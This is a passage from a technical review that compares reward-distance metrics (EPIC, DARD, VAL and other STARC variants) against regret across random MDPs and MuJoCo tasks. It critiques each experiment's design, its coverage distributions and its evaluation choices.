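The six options are EPIC's canonicalisation, DARD's canonicalisation, VAL, VALPotential, MinimalPotential, and no canonicalisation. Only VAL meets the STARC definition. VALPotential omits VAL's averaging over next states, so it removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. MinimalPotential also removes only shaping, by looking for the smallest reward that shaping can produce.

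The normalisation and distance steps each use a norm, a measure of overall size. L1 adds up the absolute values, L2 takes the square root of the sum of squares, and L∞ takes the largest absolute value. Each also has a weighted version, in which a transition counts in proportion to its probability. Normalisation can also be skipped, which gives that step seven options.

When both steps used the L2 norm, as in the original EPIC and DARD, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. The table gives the correlations when both steps use the same norm.

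| Canonicalisation | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Weighted L1 | Weighted L2 | Weighted L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.618 | 0.555 | 0.598 | 0.615 | 0.530 |
| EPIC | 0.814 | 0.778 | 0.554 | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.661 |
| DARD | 0.824 | 0.782 | 0.552 | 0.835 | 0.831 | 0.698 |
| VALPotential | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.845 | 0.735 |
| VAL | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.734 |

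The first row gives a useful baseline, since the L2 distance has a correlation of 0.618 with regret even without any canonicalisation. This is because both tend to rise as the candidate moves along the line. A correlation of 0.8 in this experiment is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

The choice of norm matters about as much as the choice of canonicalisation. Replacing EPIC's canonicalisation with VAL's while keeping L2 adds 0.078. Keeping EPIC's canonicalisation and switching to weighted L1 adds 0.052, while switching to L∞ subtracts 0.224. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. In these MDPs, the difference between them is 0.004 with the original norms but grows to 0.031 when each has its best combination (0.861 for DARD and 0.830 for EPIC).

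Using different norms for normalisation and distance can lower the correlation much more. EPIC's correlation falls to 0.052 when weighted L∞ normalises the rewards and unweighted L∞ measures the distance. That combination scales each reward mainly by its likely transitions, then compares the rewards by their largest difference on any transition, usually one that never happens. Few people would choose it, but less obviously bad combinations have the same problem. VALPotential's correlation drops to 0.240 with L1 for normalisation and L2 for distance.

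VAL is far less sensitive. Its lowest correlation is 0.707 when any normalisation is applied, though it drops below 0.2 without normalisation. With the same norms, VAL beats EPIC in 40 of 42 cases, and the tables show the same count against DARD. This is the strongest result in the experiment because it doesn't depend on finding the right combination.

### Is the winner a STARC distance?

VALPotential achieves the highest correlation, 0.876, with L1 for normalisation and weighted L1 for distance. It is not a STARC canonicalisation, so the theorems about STARC do not cover it. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting has much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions no influence. The results are consistent with this explanation, since VALPotential matches VAL only with weighted norms, and its correlation falls to 0.800 when both steps use plain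 L1.

The paper also points out that eight of the ten best distances use VAL, but this count overstates VAL's lead. VAL averages over next states, so it assigns the same value to every next state after a given action. Weighting by the next state's probability therefore multiplies the L1 and L2 norms by a constant, which cannot change a correlation. The eight entries are two distances, each listed under four names. With duplicates removed, the top ten contains four distances based on VAL, three on VALPotential and three on DARD.

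EPIC was also at a disadvantage because Skalse and colleagues used uniform distributions over all states and actions, so about 84% of the transitions in the EPIC comparison practically never occur. In their own gridworld, Gleave and colleagues gave equal weight to each state and action but included only the next state that actually follows. The nearest equivalent here, EPIC with weighted L2 for both steps, reaches 0.823, which closes more than half of the gap between EPIC and VAL. The rest of the gap may be due to EPIC's canonicalisation, which still averages over impossible transitions.

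Choosing the best-scoring distance on the same data used to score it slightly inflates its result. The 49,152 comparisons are also not independent, since they come from 192 environments and 3,072 pairs of random rewards. The gap between 0.876 and 0.873 is too small to show which distance is better, and Skalse and colleagues call their evidence on which STARC distance works best indicative, not conclusive. The gap between VAL and the original EPIC is much larger and unlikely to be due to sampling error, but it might not persist if the rewards were generated differently.

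### What the experiment counted as regret

The regret in these correlations is the two-way average mentioned earlier:

regret = ½ × [J(π_true) − J(π_cand)] / [J(π_true) − J(π_worst)] + ½ × [Ĵ(π_cand) − Ĵ(π_true)] / [Ĵ(π_cand) − Ĵ(π_far)]

Only the first half measures a loss under the true reward.

About four in ten sparse rewards are zero on every transition that can realistically happen. If one of these is the true reward, all policies get practically the same return, so no candidate can do any harm. The second half of the formula can still be large, because the policy picked for the true reward is arbitrary and may do badly under the candidate. A distance would then get credit for predicting a loss that doesn't exist. This problem affects about 8% of the true rewards.

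The second denominator is also odd because, as printed, it uses the worst policy for the reward at the far end of the line (π_far) instead of the worst policy for the candidate. Near the start of the line, these two policies are very different. π_far would earn a roughly average return under the candidate, so the denominator would cover only about half of the true range and the second regret would be about twice as large as it should be. This may be a misprint. If the code has the same formula, every distance in the experiment was scored against the same distorted target.

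The returns are estimates too. Skalse and colleagues simulated 32 episodes for each policy, one from each starting state, and stopped when the discount fell below 0.00001. Using every starting state reduces the noise, but the next states are still random. By a rough calculation, the remaining error for rewards without sparsity is a few hundredths of the range of returns. This hardly matters for a regret of 0.5, but it can be much larger than the regret of a candidate one step away from the true reward. The noise probably lowers all the correlations without obviously favoring any distance. They could have avoided it by solving 32 linear equations for each policy, which gives the exact return in an MDP with 32 states.

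The experiment compares only optimal policies, so it does not test the quantity in the STARC theorems. However, Skalse and colleagues write that it shows a tighter correlation with worst-case regret, and Nyanhongo and colleagues repeat this.

That quantity would be feasible to compute in problems this small. A policy's return is a linear function of the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, so finding the two policies with the largest loss is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve exactly. With 32 states and 4 actions, it would have 128 unknowns for each of the two policies, or 256 in total. Solving it for the same pairs of rewards would directly test whether the constants in the bounds are small enough for the theorems to be useful in practice.

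### How the choice of candidates affects the result

The candidates in the STARC experiment range from nearly identical to the true reward to unrelated to it, and almost none are opposed to it. The Pearson distance between unrelated rewards is about 0.71, so few distances in the experiment fall between 0.71 and 1. An agent trained on an unrelated reward usually gets a middling true return, so its normalised regret is around 0.5 when good and bad rewards are equally common. A distance could therefore be inaccurate for actively harmful candidates and still do well in this test.

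The candidates are also spread unevenly between the true reward and the second reward, because the random scaling makes some rewards much larger than others. If the second reward is ten times as large as the true reward and unrelated to it, the first of the sixteen candidates has a correlation of only 0.83 with the true reward. If it is a tenth as large, the candidate halfway along has a correlation of 0.995. Some pairs therefore produce mostly bad candidates and others mostly good ones.

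The generator also determines how much each canonicalisation can help. Half the random rewards include shaping, which is often larger than the reward itself and hurts any distance that doesn't remove it. Rewards on impossible transitions are random numbers of the same size as the real rewards, which favours VAL because it ignores them. A learned reward may well have arbitrary values on transitions missing from its training data, as Wulfe and colleagues argued for DARD, but a hand-written true reward usually doesn't. A learned reward may also contain much less shaping. If so, the advantage of VAL over EPIC, and of both over no canonicalisation, could be smaller for learned rewards than here.

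More importantly, moving towards a random reward spreads small errors over all transitions, whereas the most harmful errors are concentrated where an agent can exploit them. For example, suppose an environment has 32 states and 4 actions, and the true reward is 1 for half of the state-action pairs and −1 for the other half, with at least one of each in every state. The candidate reward is correct except for one state-action pair with a true reward of −1, to which it gives 2. Taking that action leaves the agent in the same state.

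The agent trained on this candidate goes to that state and repeats the action forever, because nothing else gives a reward above 1. It then gets the worst true reward on every step, so an agent that starts there has a normalised regret of 1. Yet the correlation between the two rewards is 0.97, and the Pearson distance without canonicalisation is only 0.13. A candidate made by moving from the true reward towards an unrelated random reward of equal size would reach that distance less than a quarter of the way along. An agent trained on that candidate would typically choose almost the same actions as one trained on the true reward, and would lose very little.

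*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* deliberately builds candidates of this harmful kind. In each of three random tabular MDPs, the paper picks a policy whose true return is in the bottom quarter, finds the three state-action pairs it visits most, and adds a reward bonus to them. The bonus is large enough that the candidate's optimal policy also falls in the bottom quarter, at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return in the three MDPs. The paper uses these candidates to test a method for repairing rewards, but does not use them to evaluate any reward distance. They would be a demanding addition to an experiment like the one by Skalse and colleagues, whose random lines will rarely produce similar candidates.

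### What a correlation leaves out

The correlation also depends on the range of candidates, even when the distance and the kind of error are fixed. Suppose that a distance equals regret plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the candidates' regrets are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is about 0.94. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, as they might be for a set of carefully trained reward models, it is about 0.50, although the distance is equally accurate in both cases. A correlation of 0.87 in random MDPs therefore can't be assumed to hold when comparing several good candidates, which evaluators will often have to do.

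A correlation also treats dangerous errors and harmless ones alike. Suppose 99 candidates have regrets spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each candidate's distance equals its regret. Adding one candidate with a distance of 0 and a regret of 1 lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, and the evaluator would approve this candidate even though it is the worst reward in the set. If the extra candidate instead has a distance of 1 and a regret of 0, the correlation is also 0.94, but the evaluator would only reject a perfectly good reward.

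Small differences between correlations can also come from the shape of the relationship between distance and regret. Suppose regret is the square of a distance, and the distances are spread evenly from 0 upwards. The distance then ranks every candidate perfectly, but its Pearson correlation with regret is only 0.97. Squaring the distance would raise the correlation to 1 without changing any decision. This difference of 0.03 is larger than the difference between the correlations for VAL with L1 and VAL with L2. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, would remove this effect.

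The highest regret found among all candidates below a given distance would be more useful than a correlation for deciding whether to trust a candidate. It would show, for example, whether any candidate within a distance of 0.1 had led to a serious loss. This can't be determined from the published correlations, but it could be computed from the data behind them. The result would still apply only to the kinds of candidates in the experiment.

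### Tests of SRRD without regret

The two SRRD experiments by Nyanhongo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, don't measure regret. The details of their design show what they test instead.

The first experiment compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. Some rewards were polynomials of the state and action features, with a random degree between 1 and 10, and others were random numbers. The shaping terms were between one and five times as large as the rewards. An agent acting at random collected samples for between 1 and 2,000 episodes, with 200 trials for each setting.

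The 20 × 20 gridworld has 400 states and 4 actions, which makes 640,000 conceivable transitions (400 × 4 × 400). In one version, the agent had a 10% chance of jumping to a random state, so more episodes revealed more of these transitions. In the other, it could move only to adjacent cells, so at most 1,600 transitions (0.25%) were possible, however long the agent explored.

The two rewards differ only by shaping, so the regret between them must be 0. The experiment can therefore reveal false alarms, and it gives good evidence that SRRD produces fewer than EPIC or DARD when samples are missing. But it includes no harmful candidate reward, so it can't test whether a distance would wrongly score one as close to the true reward.

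A further test added random noise to both sets of rewards, so that they no longer differed by shaping alone. As the noise increased, all three distances rose, and with the most noise they did no better than the Pearson distance without canonicalisation. Nyanhongo and colleagues interpret this as a loss of performance, but noise changes what the rewards encourage an agent to do, so the correct distance is no longer 0. The test didn't measure regret, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise was error.

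They left VAL out of the comparisons because of the computation needed for state values, which is small in a gridworld of this size. Evaluating a fixed policy means solving 400 linear equations, and value iteration is also quick. The experiment could have included both VAL and regret, which would have shown whether SRRD's resistance to missing samples makes it worse at detecting bad rewards.

The second experiment, which identifies agents from their rewards, comes closer to answering that question. Nyanhongo and colleagues wrote some of the rewards by hand and computed others with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. They used 70% of the rewards to label the remaining 30%.

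For hand-written rewards in the gridworld, SRRD identified the right agent 75.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for DARD, 69.3% for EPIC and 69.8% for the Pearson distance without canonicalisation. These rewards included deliberate shaping, which SRRD is designed to remove. The differences were smaller for rewards learned with AIRL, an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning, where SRRD scored 86.2%, DARD 85.0%, EPIC 84.9% and the Pearson distance without canonicalisation 82.3%.

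Recognising which agent a reward came from is a different task from predicting regret. Two agents that take different but equally good routes to the same goal have different labels, even if swapping their rewards would cause no regret. A reward with one exploitable error may still be closest to the other rewards from the same agent, so the classifier would label it correctly even though a new policy trained on it could fail completely.

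## MuJoCo and other continuous control tasks

A robot arm's joint angles and speeds can take any value within a range, so a table can't list all its states. Researchers usually study such systems in a simulator, often MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. A MuJoCo state is a list of real numbers, such as positions and velocities, and an action is usually a set of forces on the joints.

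### Estimating distance and regret without a table

A computer can average over every transition in a tabular problem, but in a continuous task the experimenter has to run some policy, record the transitions and estimate the distance from that sample. The coverage distribution therefore depends on the policy. A random policy may never get far from its starting point, while an expert policy may only ever take one route.

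Value iteration no longer works either, so a trained policy has to stand in for the optimal one. Gleave and colleagues and Wulfe and colleagues both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a neural network policy in small steps and may stop short of the optimum. Suppose the policy trained on the true reward falls short of its optimum by δ_true, and the policy trained on the candidate earns δ_cand less true return than the candidate's optimal policy would. Then

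measured loss = regret + δ_cand − δ_true

If training on the true reward is difficult, δ_true is large and the measured loss can be negative. δ_cand can also be negative, because a policy half-trained on a bad candidate reward may do less harm than a fully trained one.

The worst policy is also unknown, so the results below are raw returns instead of normalised regret and can't be compared across tasks.

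The theory only partly applies to continuous tasks. Gleave and colleagues extend their regret bound to continuous spaces with a Lipschitz assumption, which limits how quickly rewards can change between nearby transitions. In place of K, the bound uses the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Several of the rewards below violate the assumption because they jump at the edge of a goal region. The STARC theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions.

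### Equivalent rewards in PointMass

In PointMass, the simplest of these tasks, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. Gleave and colleagues wrote several rewards for it by hand. Sparse gives a reward of 1 within 0.05 of the origin, Dense is a shaped version of Sparse, and Magnitude is minus the distance from the origin. Sparse and Dense each come with and without a penalty on acceleration. The two versions with the penalty are equivalent to each other, as are the two without it.

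The correct distance within each pair is 0, and EPIC's estimates were below 0.001. For an equivalent pair, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58. ERC's error comes from random starting positions and NPEC's from gradient descent, both weaknesses described earlier. Collecting more episodes would not help ERC, because its estimate is already precise but converges to the wrong value.

The paper also reports how long 25 comparisons took on one workstation. EPIC took just under two hours, and a faster version with 4,096 samples in each batch took 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. NPEC took more than eight hours according to the timing table, although the main text gives 31 hours. Training three policies on each of the five rewards would have taken about four hours. In this task, full EPIC saves only about half that time, but the faster version is hundreds of times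 faster than training and precise enough for most purposes.

PointMass tests whether a distance between rewards ignores harmless changes, but not whether it predicts a loss in return, because the paper reports no returns for these rewards. The same is true of the paper's tests in HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that run and hop. Gleave and colleagues judge those distances against their own intuitions.

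In Hopper, the EPIC distance between any running reward and any backflipping reward is about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards. The ERC distance is lower when both rewards favour the same direction. The ERC result seems more informative to me, because a robot that backflips forwards does move forwards, but only the regrets could show whether it is. In both robot tasks, NPEC often exceeded its theoretical maximum of 1.

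### Distances and returns in PointMaze

PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal, does compare distances with returns. Gleave and colleagues trained four candidate rewards:

- Regress is a network fitted directly to the true reward's values.
- Pref is a network fitted to comparisons between five-step pieces of trajectory, with the true reward deciding each comparison.
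- AIRL SO and AIRL SA use AIRL on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. SO takes only states as input, and SA also takes actions.

They wrote a fifth candidate, Mirage, by hand. They then trained policies on every reward with nine random seeds and averaged the true returns.

Each distance was computed under three coverage distributions. One comes from random actions and one from an expert policy. The third mixes the two by switching between them with probability 0.05 at each step, so each policy runs for about 20 steps at a time. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000.

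| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixed | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Regress | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Pref | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL SO | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL SA | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

EPIC distinguishes the good rewards from the bad ones among the four learned rewards under every coverage distribution. Regress and Pref have small distances from the true reward, and policies trained on them earn near-expert returns. The AIRL rewards have large distances, and new policies trained on them fail, although the policies trained alongside them did well. The results are similar in a maze with the wall moved.

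The size of the distance predicts the size of the loss less well. Under mixed coverage, AIRL SO has a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward after canonicalisation, while AIRL SA has a correlation of −0.60. Their returns differ by only 3.4, compared with about 22 between AIRL SO and the good rewards. Perhaps the return cannot fall much further once an agent never reaches the goal.

EPIC also depends less on the coverage distribution than the two baselines, NPEC and ERC. With EPIC, AIRL SO is about eight times as far from the true reward as Pref under random actions and about five times as far under expert coverage. That ratio falls from 96 to 2 with NPEC and from 22 to about 1.5 with ERC.

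Gleave and colleagues also saved checkpoints of each learned reward during its training and trained policies on them. Distance and regret moved closely together as training continued. The checkpoints include some rewards of intermediate quality, which the main table lacks, but most come from a reward that is improving, so any quantity that shrinks as a reward model trains, such as its training error, would probably have tracked regret too.

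### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make the distances fail. This reward equals the true one everywhere except near one state, the "mirage", where it gives more than the agent can get at the real goal. The mirage is far from the agent, on the other side of the wall. An agent acting at random rarely gets there, and an expert heading for the goal doesn't pass near it.

Under random actions, Mirage has an EPIC distance of 17.0 on the table's scale, less than half that of Regress. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.5 to 35.2, presumably because the estimate depends on a few rare visits to the mirage, but even the upper end is slightly below the distance for Regress. Under expert coverage, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's distance from itself. An evaluator using either distribution would have chosen Mirage over all the learned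 rewards, but policies trained on Mirage failed about as badly as those trained on AIRL SA.

NPEC has the same problem. ERC does slightly better under random actions, where it ranks Mirage behind Regress and Pref, but it still gives Mirage only 35 on the same scale, compared with 549 for AIRL SO.

Mixed coverage reveals the trap because the expert takes the agent around the wall, then the random policy takes over and wanders off the route to the goal. The EPIC distance rises to 397, almost the same as for AIRL SO.

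Mirage is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, but the bound is too loose to be useful there because Mirage's optimal policy goes to the mirage, which random and expert coverage almost never include. In practice, an evaluator doesn't know in advance where the candidate's optimal policy will go.

The mixed distribution also relies on an expert that Gleave and colleagues trained on the true reward. Outside a benchmark, evaluators would have to use human demonstrations or some other competent policy. They could also train a policy on the candidate reward and add its transitions to the sample, which should expose a trap like Mirage if training succeeds, but this requires the policy training that reward distances were supposed to avoid. Even mixed coverage detected this trap only because the mixed policy reached the mirage, and it would have missed a trap in a part of the maze that the policy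 never visited.

### Deliberately poor coverage

Gleave and colleagues also computed the distances under four coverage distributions that they expected to work badly. Two sample each transition's start and end states independently, so most of the transitions are impossible. The third comes from a random agent confined to a small square away from the goal, and the fourth from a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal. Mirage has the smallest EPIC distance under all four.

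The paper's table shows that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes under two of these distributions, although the paper reports a change under only one. In the small square, Pref and AIRL SA both move ahead of Regress. When the agent goes to the wrong corner, AIRL SA moves ahead of AIRL SO. By the same count, NPEC's ranking also changes under two distributions, so EPIC has no advantage over it here.

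The result in the small square is particularly misleading. Regress gets a distance of 0.705, as if it were unrelated to the true reward, but policies trained on it are nearly as good as the expert. This is probably because the true reward hardly varies within the small square, so small errors in the learned reward make up most of the variation. A narrow coverage distribution can therefore make a good reward look bad, as well as hide a trap.

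### Tests of DARD in Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC in two other tasks. In Bouncing Balls, a custom simulation, the agent has to reach a random goal while avoiding balls that move unpredictably. In Reacher, a MuJoCo task, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They repeated the whole process, from data collection to policy training, with five random seeds.

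There were five candidates besides the true reward. Shaped is the true reward with potential shaping based on the distance to the goal. Feasibility equals Shaped on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. Regress is a network fitted to Shaped, and Shuffled Regress is a similar network trained on mismatched transitions like those that EPIC samples. Pref is learned from comparisons labeled according to the true return.

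The table gives distances from the true reward under random actions, multiplied by 1,000, with true returns.

| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled Regress | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
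| Regress | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Pref | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, the EPIC distance to the true reward is slightly smaller for Pref (165) than for Regress (182), yet policies trained on Pref earned 32.8, while those trained on Regress earned 82.3. The two distances differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so it is more accurate to say that EPIC failed to distinguish the two rewards than that it reliably ranked them in the wrong order. Failing to distinguish them is nearly as bad for an evaluator who has to choose one.

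DARD gets the order right, with 49.7 for Regress and 63.5 for Pref. This gap is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the difference in returns. The gap between Shuffled Regress and Regress is larger (18.8 against 13.8), even though those two rewards led to almost the same return. A reader could not tell from the three DARD distances alone that the large loss in return was between Regress and Pref.

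Part of that loss may also come from policy training. The standard error of Pref's return is 5.0, compared with 1.3 for Regress, so some Pref runs did much worse than others. If Pref is harder to optimise, longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### Why EPIC failed

Wulfe and colleagues blame the impossible transitions in EPIC's canonicalisation, and two of their candidates test this explanation directly.

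Feasibility differs from Shaped only on impossible transitions. Policies trained on Feasibility do well because an agent never makes those transitions, but its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls is 642, the same as its Pearson distance without canonicalisation. The noise probably averages to about zero, so the canonicalisation has almost nothing to subtract and leaves the shaping in place.

Shuffled Regress is the more important evidence because it is a learned reward. Training on the kinds of transitions that EPIC samples lowers the EPIC distance from 690 to 14.4 in Bouncing Balls and from 182 to 27.3 in Reacher, while the returns barely change. This strongly suggests that Regress had large distances because its outputs on impossible transitions were unreliable.

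The size of the effect in Bouncing Balls is partly due to the experiment's design. Wulfe and colleagues gave the networks input features chosen to be unreliable on impossible transitions, such as the squared distance between the two states. If an agent appears to teleport across the scene, this distance is far larger than any in the training data. In Reacher, where the networks received the states and actions directly, the effect was smaller.

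The results also explain why EPIC did so well in PointMaze. The true reward there depends only on the current state and action. Wulfe and colleagues point out that a learned reward will then tend to ignore the next state, so it hardly matters whether that state is possible.

### What DARD gives up

DARD relies on a dynamics model, so it assumes that the dynamics will stay the same after deployment. A home robot's dynamics could change if someone moved the furniture or replaced a motor. A reward that leads to good behavior under the old dynamics but bad behavior under the new ones could then have a small DARD distance.

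The dynamics model can also be wrong. Wulfe and colleagues repeated the tests with a learned model and got similar distances in most cases. Videos on their project page show the model's predictions for Reacher nearly overlapping with the real movements, except in some cases such as very fast ones.

One exception was expert coverage in Reacher, where the distance for Regress fell from 184 to 143. The learned model exaggerated small movements near the target, so it predicted too few states near the edge of the goal region, where the rewards are hardest to learn. This made the candidates look better than they were. A driving model that never predicts collisions could cause a larger error of the same kind, hiding differences in how rewards score collisions unless the coverage data contain some.

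DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, because the differences between them then come mostly from errors in the learned reward. In PointMaze, Wulfe and colleagues found that Regress had a DARD distance of 195 and an EPIC distance of 14.8, on the scale used above. When they made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, the DARD distance fell to 16.3.

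They had already changed Reacher for the same reason, lengthening its steps and adding a bonus for reaching the target. Each paper therefore features a task that suits its own distance, PointMaze for EPIC and the modified Reacher for DARD. Neither set of results shows which distance would do better on a task not chosen or adjusted with one of them in mind.

### A STARC distance in Reacher

Skalse and colleagues tested one STARC distance in Reacher, using VAL for canonicalisation and the L2 norm for the other two steps. They trained a neural network to estimate a random policy's values V, then used randomly chosen states and actions, with their real next states, to estimate the distance. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites.

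| Candidate | Correct distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.897 |
| True reward with a second, less important target | Small | 1.257 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.378 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.706 |

The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but their values are inaccurate. An equivalent reward should have a distance of 0 but gets about 0.9. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise always increases the distance. This doesn't explain the last row, where the estimate is too small.

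The errors fit a different pattern, in which noise makes every pair of rewards look less related than it is. Independent errors in the estimates of V would make the two canonical rewards less related, moving the distance towards 1.41 from either side. The estimates imply a similarity of 0.60 for the equivalent reward (the correct value is 1) and −0.46 for the opposite reward (the correct value is −1).

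The reward with a second target is more worrying, because it is the only candidate that resembles the true reward without being equivalent to it. Its estimated distance from the true reward is much closer to the random reward's than to the shaped reward's. Skalse and colleagues argue that inflated distances are not a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. That may be true for candidates as different as these four, but noise of this size could easily reverse the order of two reasonably good reward models. Estimating the distance from the true reward to itself, with V trained separately each time, would have shown how much noise to expect.

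The experiment includes no policy returns or regrets, so it doesn't test whether STARC distances predict regret. The evidence that they do still comes from the random MDPs.

### Few candidates and noisy returns

Each comparison between distances and returns uses about six rewards, including the true one. In PointMaze, the correlation between EPIC distance under random actions and return is −0.99 for the four learned rewards. But these rewards form two clusters. Regress and Pref have returns near −5.5, and the two AIRL rewards have returns between −27 and −31. Labeling the first pair 0 and the second pair 1 also gives a correlation of −0.99 with return. The high correlation therefore shows that EPIC separated the clusters, which a random ordering of the four rewards would do one time in six. Adding Mirage weakens the correlation to −0.60.

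Gleave and colleagues could have tested more candidate rewards with little extra work. They ran each version of AIRL with five seeds and kept only the run with the highest true return, leaving eight other learned rewards out of the comparison.

In Reacher, five of the six rewards lead to returns between 78 and 84, and only Pref is clearly worse. The main results from that task therefore test whether a distance can identify one bad reward. Bouncing Balls doesn't have even one clearly bad reward, because policies trained on Pref did better than those trained on the true reward.

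In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on each of the five candidate rewards earned a higher true return than policies trained on the true reward. The true reward is hard to learn from because it gives nothing until the agent reaches the goal, while the candidates based on shaping guide the agent towards the goal. Shaped is equivalent to the true reward, so its real regret is 0, but policies trained on it earned 25% more than those trained on the true reward. Every candidate would have negative regret if measured against the policy trained on the true reward. Using the best policy found with any reward as the reference would at least avoid negative values, and in Bouncing Balls it would give Pref a loss of 1.4.

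The difference in return between Shaped and Feasibility is a rough measure of the remaining noise. The two rewards are the same on every possible transition, so any difference in return must come from chance. The difference is 0.2 in Bouncing Balls and 5.0 in Reacher. The returns for Reacher's five good rewards are all within 5.0 of one another, so their order is very weak evidence of which reward is better.

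Results also vary between research groups. Wulfe and colleagues used the same settings as the original experiment to learn the reward, but could not exactly reproduce the PointMaze returns. Their policies trained on Regress earned −8.02, compared with −5.47 in the original.

In a supplementary experiment with many more candidates, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 rewards for Reacher by randomly weighting three components: a penalty for distance from the target, a penalty for large actions, and a bonus for reaching the target. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher true returns. Much of this relationship depends on the bonus, though, because its weight could be negative, which teaches the arm to stay away from the target.

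Some rewards close to the true reward still led to poor returns because they relied mostly on the bonus and gave the agent little guidance. Wulfe and colleagues report from earlier experiments that such policies do well with more training, so the low returns reflect slow training, not a bad reward. Conversely, some rewards with almost no penalty on large actions had large distances under random actions but high returns, because the arm moved quickly to the target and then stayed mostly still. The experiment did not include EPIC, so it can't show which distance is better.

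The results also give no cut-off distance that would work across tasks. An EPIC distance of 0.69 was harmless in Bouncing Balls, but in PointMaze, rewards with distances of 0.57 and 0.017 (Mirage) both failed. A DARD distance of 0.110 in Bouncing Balls corresponded to 89% of the best return found there, but a distance of 0.064 in Reacher corresponded to only 39%. An evaluator would have to calibrate the distance separately for each task, using candidates whose regret is already known.

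Such a calibration would be practical in the simplest tasks. Gleave and colleagues needed about 16 minutes to train one PointMass policy, so training five policies for each of 100 candidates would take less than six days on the same workstation. The candidates could range from rewards with small errors to traps like Mirage.

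## Policy training and held-out accuracy as evaluation methods

The previous two sections used the returns of trained policies to judge reward distances. Training a policy on a candidate reward is also a way to evaluate that reward. Researchers use this method and held-out preference accuracy the most, but both can give a good score to a reward with high regret.

### How a rollout can mislead

The rollout method gives a false negative when the reward is fine but training fails. In Bouncing Balls, for example, an evaluator who relied on returns alone would have ranked the true reward last.

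A false positive occurs when a wrong reward happens to produce good behaviour in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, is predictive only for the transitions that occur during testing. In an MDP with 32 states and 4 actions, a deterministic policy uses at most 32 of the 128 state-action pairs. If that policy is optimal for the candidate reward, the evaluator learns that the rewards for the other 96 pairs are not high enough to change the agent's behaviour, but not that they are correct.

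Repeatedly revising and retesting a reward makes a flawed one more likely to pass. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) warns of reward overfitting, where designers keep adjusting a reward until it works for one training algorithm or one configuration of the environment. The final rollout then looks good partly because the designers discarded every version that did not.

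### Rollouts as the source of regret

Researchers also use regret measured from rollouts to judge distances. When a candidate reward is close to the true reward under a distance but the policy trained on the candidate does badly, either the distance is wrong or the training failed. Wulfe and colleagues blamed slow training for such cases in Reacher. They had some evidence, but if researchers explained every such case this way, no result could count against the distance.

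Comparing the candidate's return for the policy trained on it with its return for a policy known to be good at the task can help separate the two explanations, and takes only a few extra episodes. If the good policy earns more candidate reward, training fell short, because a better policy for the candidate was available. If the trained policy earns more candidate reward but less true reward, the candidate has ranked the two policies wrongly, and more training is unlikely to help.

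### The AIRL policies in PointMaze

AIRL trains a reward and a policy together. One network learns to tell an expert's transitions from those of the current policy, called the generator, and the generator learns to make its transitions look like the expert's. The reward comes from the first network. An evaluator can therefore judge it by the generator, which already exists, or train a new policy from scratch. Gleave and colleagues did both, with very different results:

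| Reward | Generator | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| AIRL SO | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL SA | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL SA looks slightly better than the true reward when judged by its generator, but new policies trained on the same reward fail completely. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the generator's transitions but not on the different transitions a new policy makes while learning.

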